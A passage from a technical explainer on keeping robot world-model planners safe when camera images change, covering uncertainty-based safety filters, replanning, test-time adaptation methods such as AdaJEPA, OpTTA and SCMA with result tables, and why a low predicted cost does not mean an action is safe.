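where $u(A)$ is the estimated uncertainty and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This works only if some plans are more uncertain than others. If a new tablecloth raises $u$ equally for every candidate, the penalty cancels when the planner compares them, just as the wallpaper's extra cost of 9 did. A fixed limit on $u$ can respond to such a general rise, but it may then rule out every action.

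UNISafe, the method of Seo and colleagues, uses a limit. An ensemble predicts the next latent state, and the method subtracts the randomness that each member predicts from the total spread, which leaves their disagreement $u$. It then defines a safety margin

$$\ell(z, u) = \min\{\ell_{\text{known}}(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The margin is negative if the model recognises a failure or if $u$ exceeds the limit $\epsilon$. Inside the world model, UNISafe trains a monitor that estimates whether the robot can still avoid a negative margin, and a fallback policy that tries to do so. During operation, the fallback takes over whenever the monitor's value for the proposed action falls below a small threshold.

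In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one. Each row below comes from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and ensemble disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
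| Known failures and total uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

Adding disagreement to the filter cut failures by a third compared with a filter that covered only known failures. Using total uncertainty instead, which includes ordinary randomness, cut them slightly further but often kept the robot from finishing its task.

Seo and colleagues set the limit by *conformal prediction* on held-out recordings. They take a high quantile of $u$ in each recording, sort these values, and choose one near the top. With 99 recordings and a tolerated error of 5%, for example, they choose the 95th smallest value. A new trajectory from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of staying within the limit for all but a small, chosen fraction of its steps.

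This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not missed alarms, and it no longer applies once the lighting changes. Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that no visual distractions appear during operation. In their test on the simulated car, the monitor detected 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated limit, but only 43% with the limit raised by 0.3. An uncertainty estimate that was 0.3 too low everywhere would have the same effect as raising the limit by 0.3.

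### Replanning and stopping

Executing less of each plan before taking a new image helps correct an error only if the new image reveals it, which it does not when the encoder has a constant offset. In *Adapt for Planning, Not just Prediction*, Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026) tested a planner that executed only the first fifth of each plan and replanned up to 30 times. Under seven image corruptions, LeWorldModel's average success rate still fell from 80.0% to 58.5% on Push-T and from 98.4% to 52.8% on Reacher. They did not compare replanning intervals, so frequent replanning may have prevented larger losses.

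Frequent replanning also needs a fast model. On their hardware, one replanning cycle took about 0.12 seconds with LeWorldModel and 3 seconds with DINO-WM.

If replanning does not help, the robot can hand over to a fallback controller or stop. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest that a car could pull over when it rejects its camera images. Such responses depend on the alarm coming early enough and the fallback working without the faulty information. UNISafe's fallback policy uses the same encoder as its monitor, so one encoding error can affect both. Stopping needs no image, but it isn't always safe, for instance when a robot arm is holding a heavy object over someone's hand.

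### Adapting the model to unlabelled images

The remaining option is to adjust the model using the images that arrive during operation. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this approach to Yu Sun and colleagues, who in 2020 adapted an image classifier to each test image by training it to recognise how the image had been rotated. Nicklas Hansen and colleagues then applied the idea to control with a method called PAD.

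A world model gets a training example from every action, because the next image shows what it should have predicted. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) uses these examples to adapt a planner whose goal is given as an image. After each executed part of a plan, it takes one gradient step on the prediction error over the five most recent transitions, usually changing only the last layers of the encoder and predictor. Every episode starts from the original weights, so a bad adjustment does not carry over to the next episode. Soni and colleagues instead leave the original weights unchanged and train small added modules.

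AdaJEPA clearly improved success on Push-T under blur, noise and darkness, but its gains were modest when the block or the landmark turned red. The method learns from prediction errors, so it can correct an underestimate of movement, which produces an error at every step, but not a constant position offset, which produces none.

Mete and colleagues point out a related problem. The agent observes the outcomes of only the actions it chooses, so its model can become accurate about those while remaining wrong about the actions that would reach the goal. Their method, OpTTA, minimises

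$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{plan}}$ is the average predicted goal cost of the planner's candidates. It changes the model, not the actions, to make that cost lower. The model becomes optimistic, the planner tries actions it would otherwise have dismissed, and the outcomes correct the model if the optimism was wrong.

The table gives success rates when only the predictor adapts. "Straightened JEPA" is a model trained to make its latent trajectories straighter.

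| Model and task | Ordinary, frozen | Ordinary, OpTTA | Corrupted, frozen | Corrupted, AdaJEPA | Corrupted, OpTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel, Push-T | 80.0% | 92.0% | 58.5% | 62.4% | 68.5% |
| LeWorldModel, Reacher | 98.4% | 100.0% | 52.8% | 60.3% | 70.8% |
| LeWorldModel, TwoRooms | 93.6% | 91.2% | 61.0% | 57.6% | 57.2% |
| Straightened JEPA, Push-T | 68.4% | 91.6% | 47.8% | 58.3% | 74.0% |
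| DINO-WM, Push-T | 76.7% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 58.8% |

Part of the gain from adaptation is unrelated to changes in appearance. On Push-T, OpTTA raised LeWorldModel's success by 12 points on ordinary images and by 10 on corrupted ones, so it did not reduce the loss from corruption. On Reacher, adaptation reduced that loss from 46 points to 29. On TwoRooms, both methods made the planner worse, and Mete and colleagues do not establish why.

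Optimism also conflicts with the caution of a safety filter. When Mete and colleagues reversed the sign of the planning term, success fell below AdaJEPA's on both tasks they tried. But a failed attempt in these simulations only wastes time. A real robot that acts on an optimistic prediction may break something before the outcome can correct the model.

Another approach leaves the whole model unchanged and cleans the image first. In *Self-Consistent Model-based Adaptation for Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou, Ying and colleagues (2025) train a denoising network during operation with a method called SCMA. The cleaned images must match what a frozen world model predicts for the actions taken, and a second network must be able to recover the original images from them. The second condition stops the denoiser from producing a clean picture of some other scene. Where rewards are available, the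 model must also be able to predict them from the cleaned images.

On five control tasks with video backgrounds, SCMA averaged 841 out of 1,000, compared with 159 for PAD and 58 for MoVie, the method designed for camera changes. Without rewards, SCMA's average fell to 317, and its score for catching a ball in a cup fell from 809 to 215. Rewards direct the denoiser towards small but important objects such as the ball. They also determine which distortion to undo when different distortions can produce the same distribution of images. A robot working towards a goal image usually has no rewards.

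SCMA's theory assumes that the distortion destroys no information. The method still averaged a score of 895 when a random quarter of each image was hidden, perhaps because the world model could fill gaps from earlier frames. Adaptation took 400,000 steps for the video backgrounds, or about 11 hours at ten steps per second, although most tasks came close to their final score after a tenth of that. Adaptation at this speed may suit a robot that moves permanently to a new room, but not one that must respond to a changed lamp within seconds.

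### Low predicted cost and safety

Suppose new wallpaper makes the encoder's estimate of the robot's position 0.4 too low. The robot is at 0, its goal is at 1, and there is a wall at 1.2. Because the encoder places the robot at −0.4, the planner chooses a movement of 1.4 and predicts that the robot will land exactly on the goal, but the robot hits the wall.

If the wallpaper was already up when the episode began, surprise stays at zero until the collision. The members of an ensemble agree, and adaptation has no error to learn from. The goal cost also has no term for the wall. A low predicted cost under a changed image therefore does not mean that the action is safe. The controller needs safety limits based on measurements that the wallpaper cannot alter, such as contact force, joint angles or the distance to the wall measured by a laser scanner.
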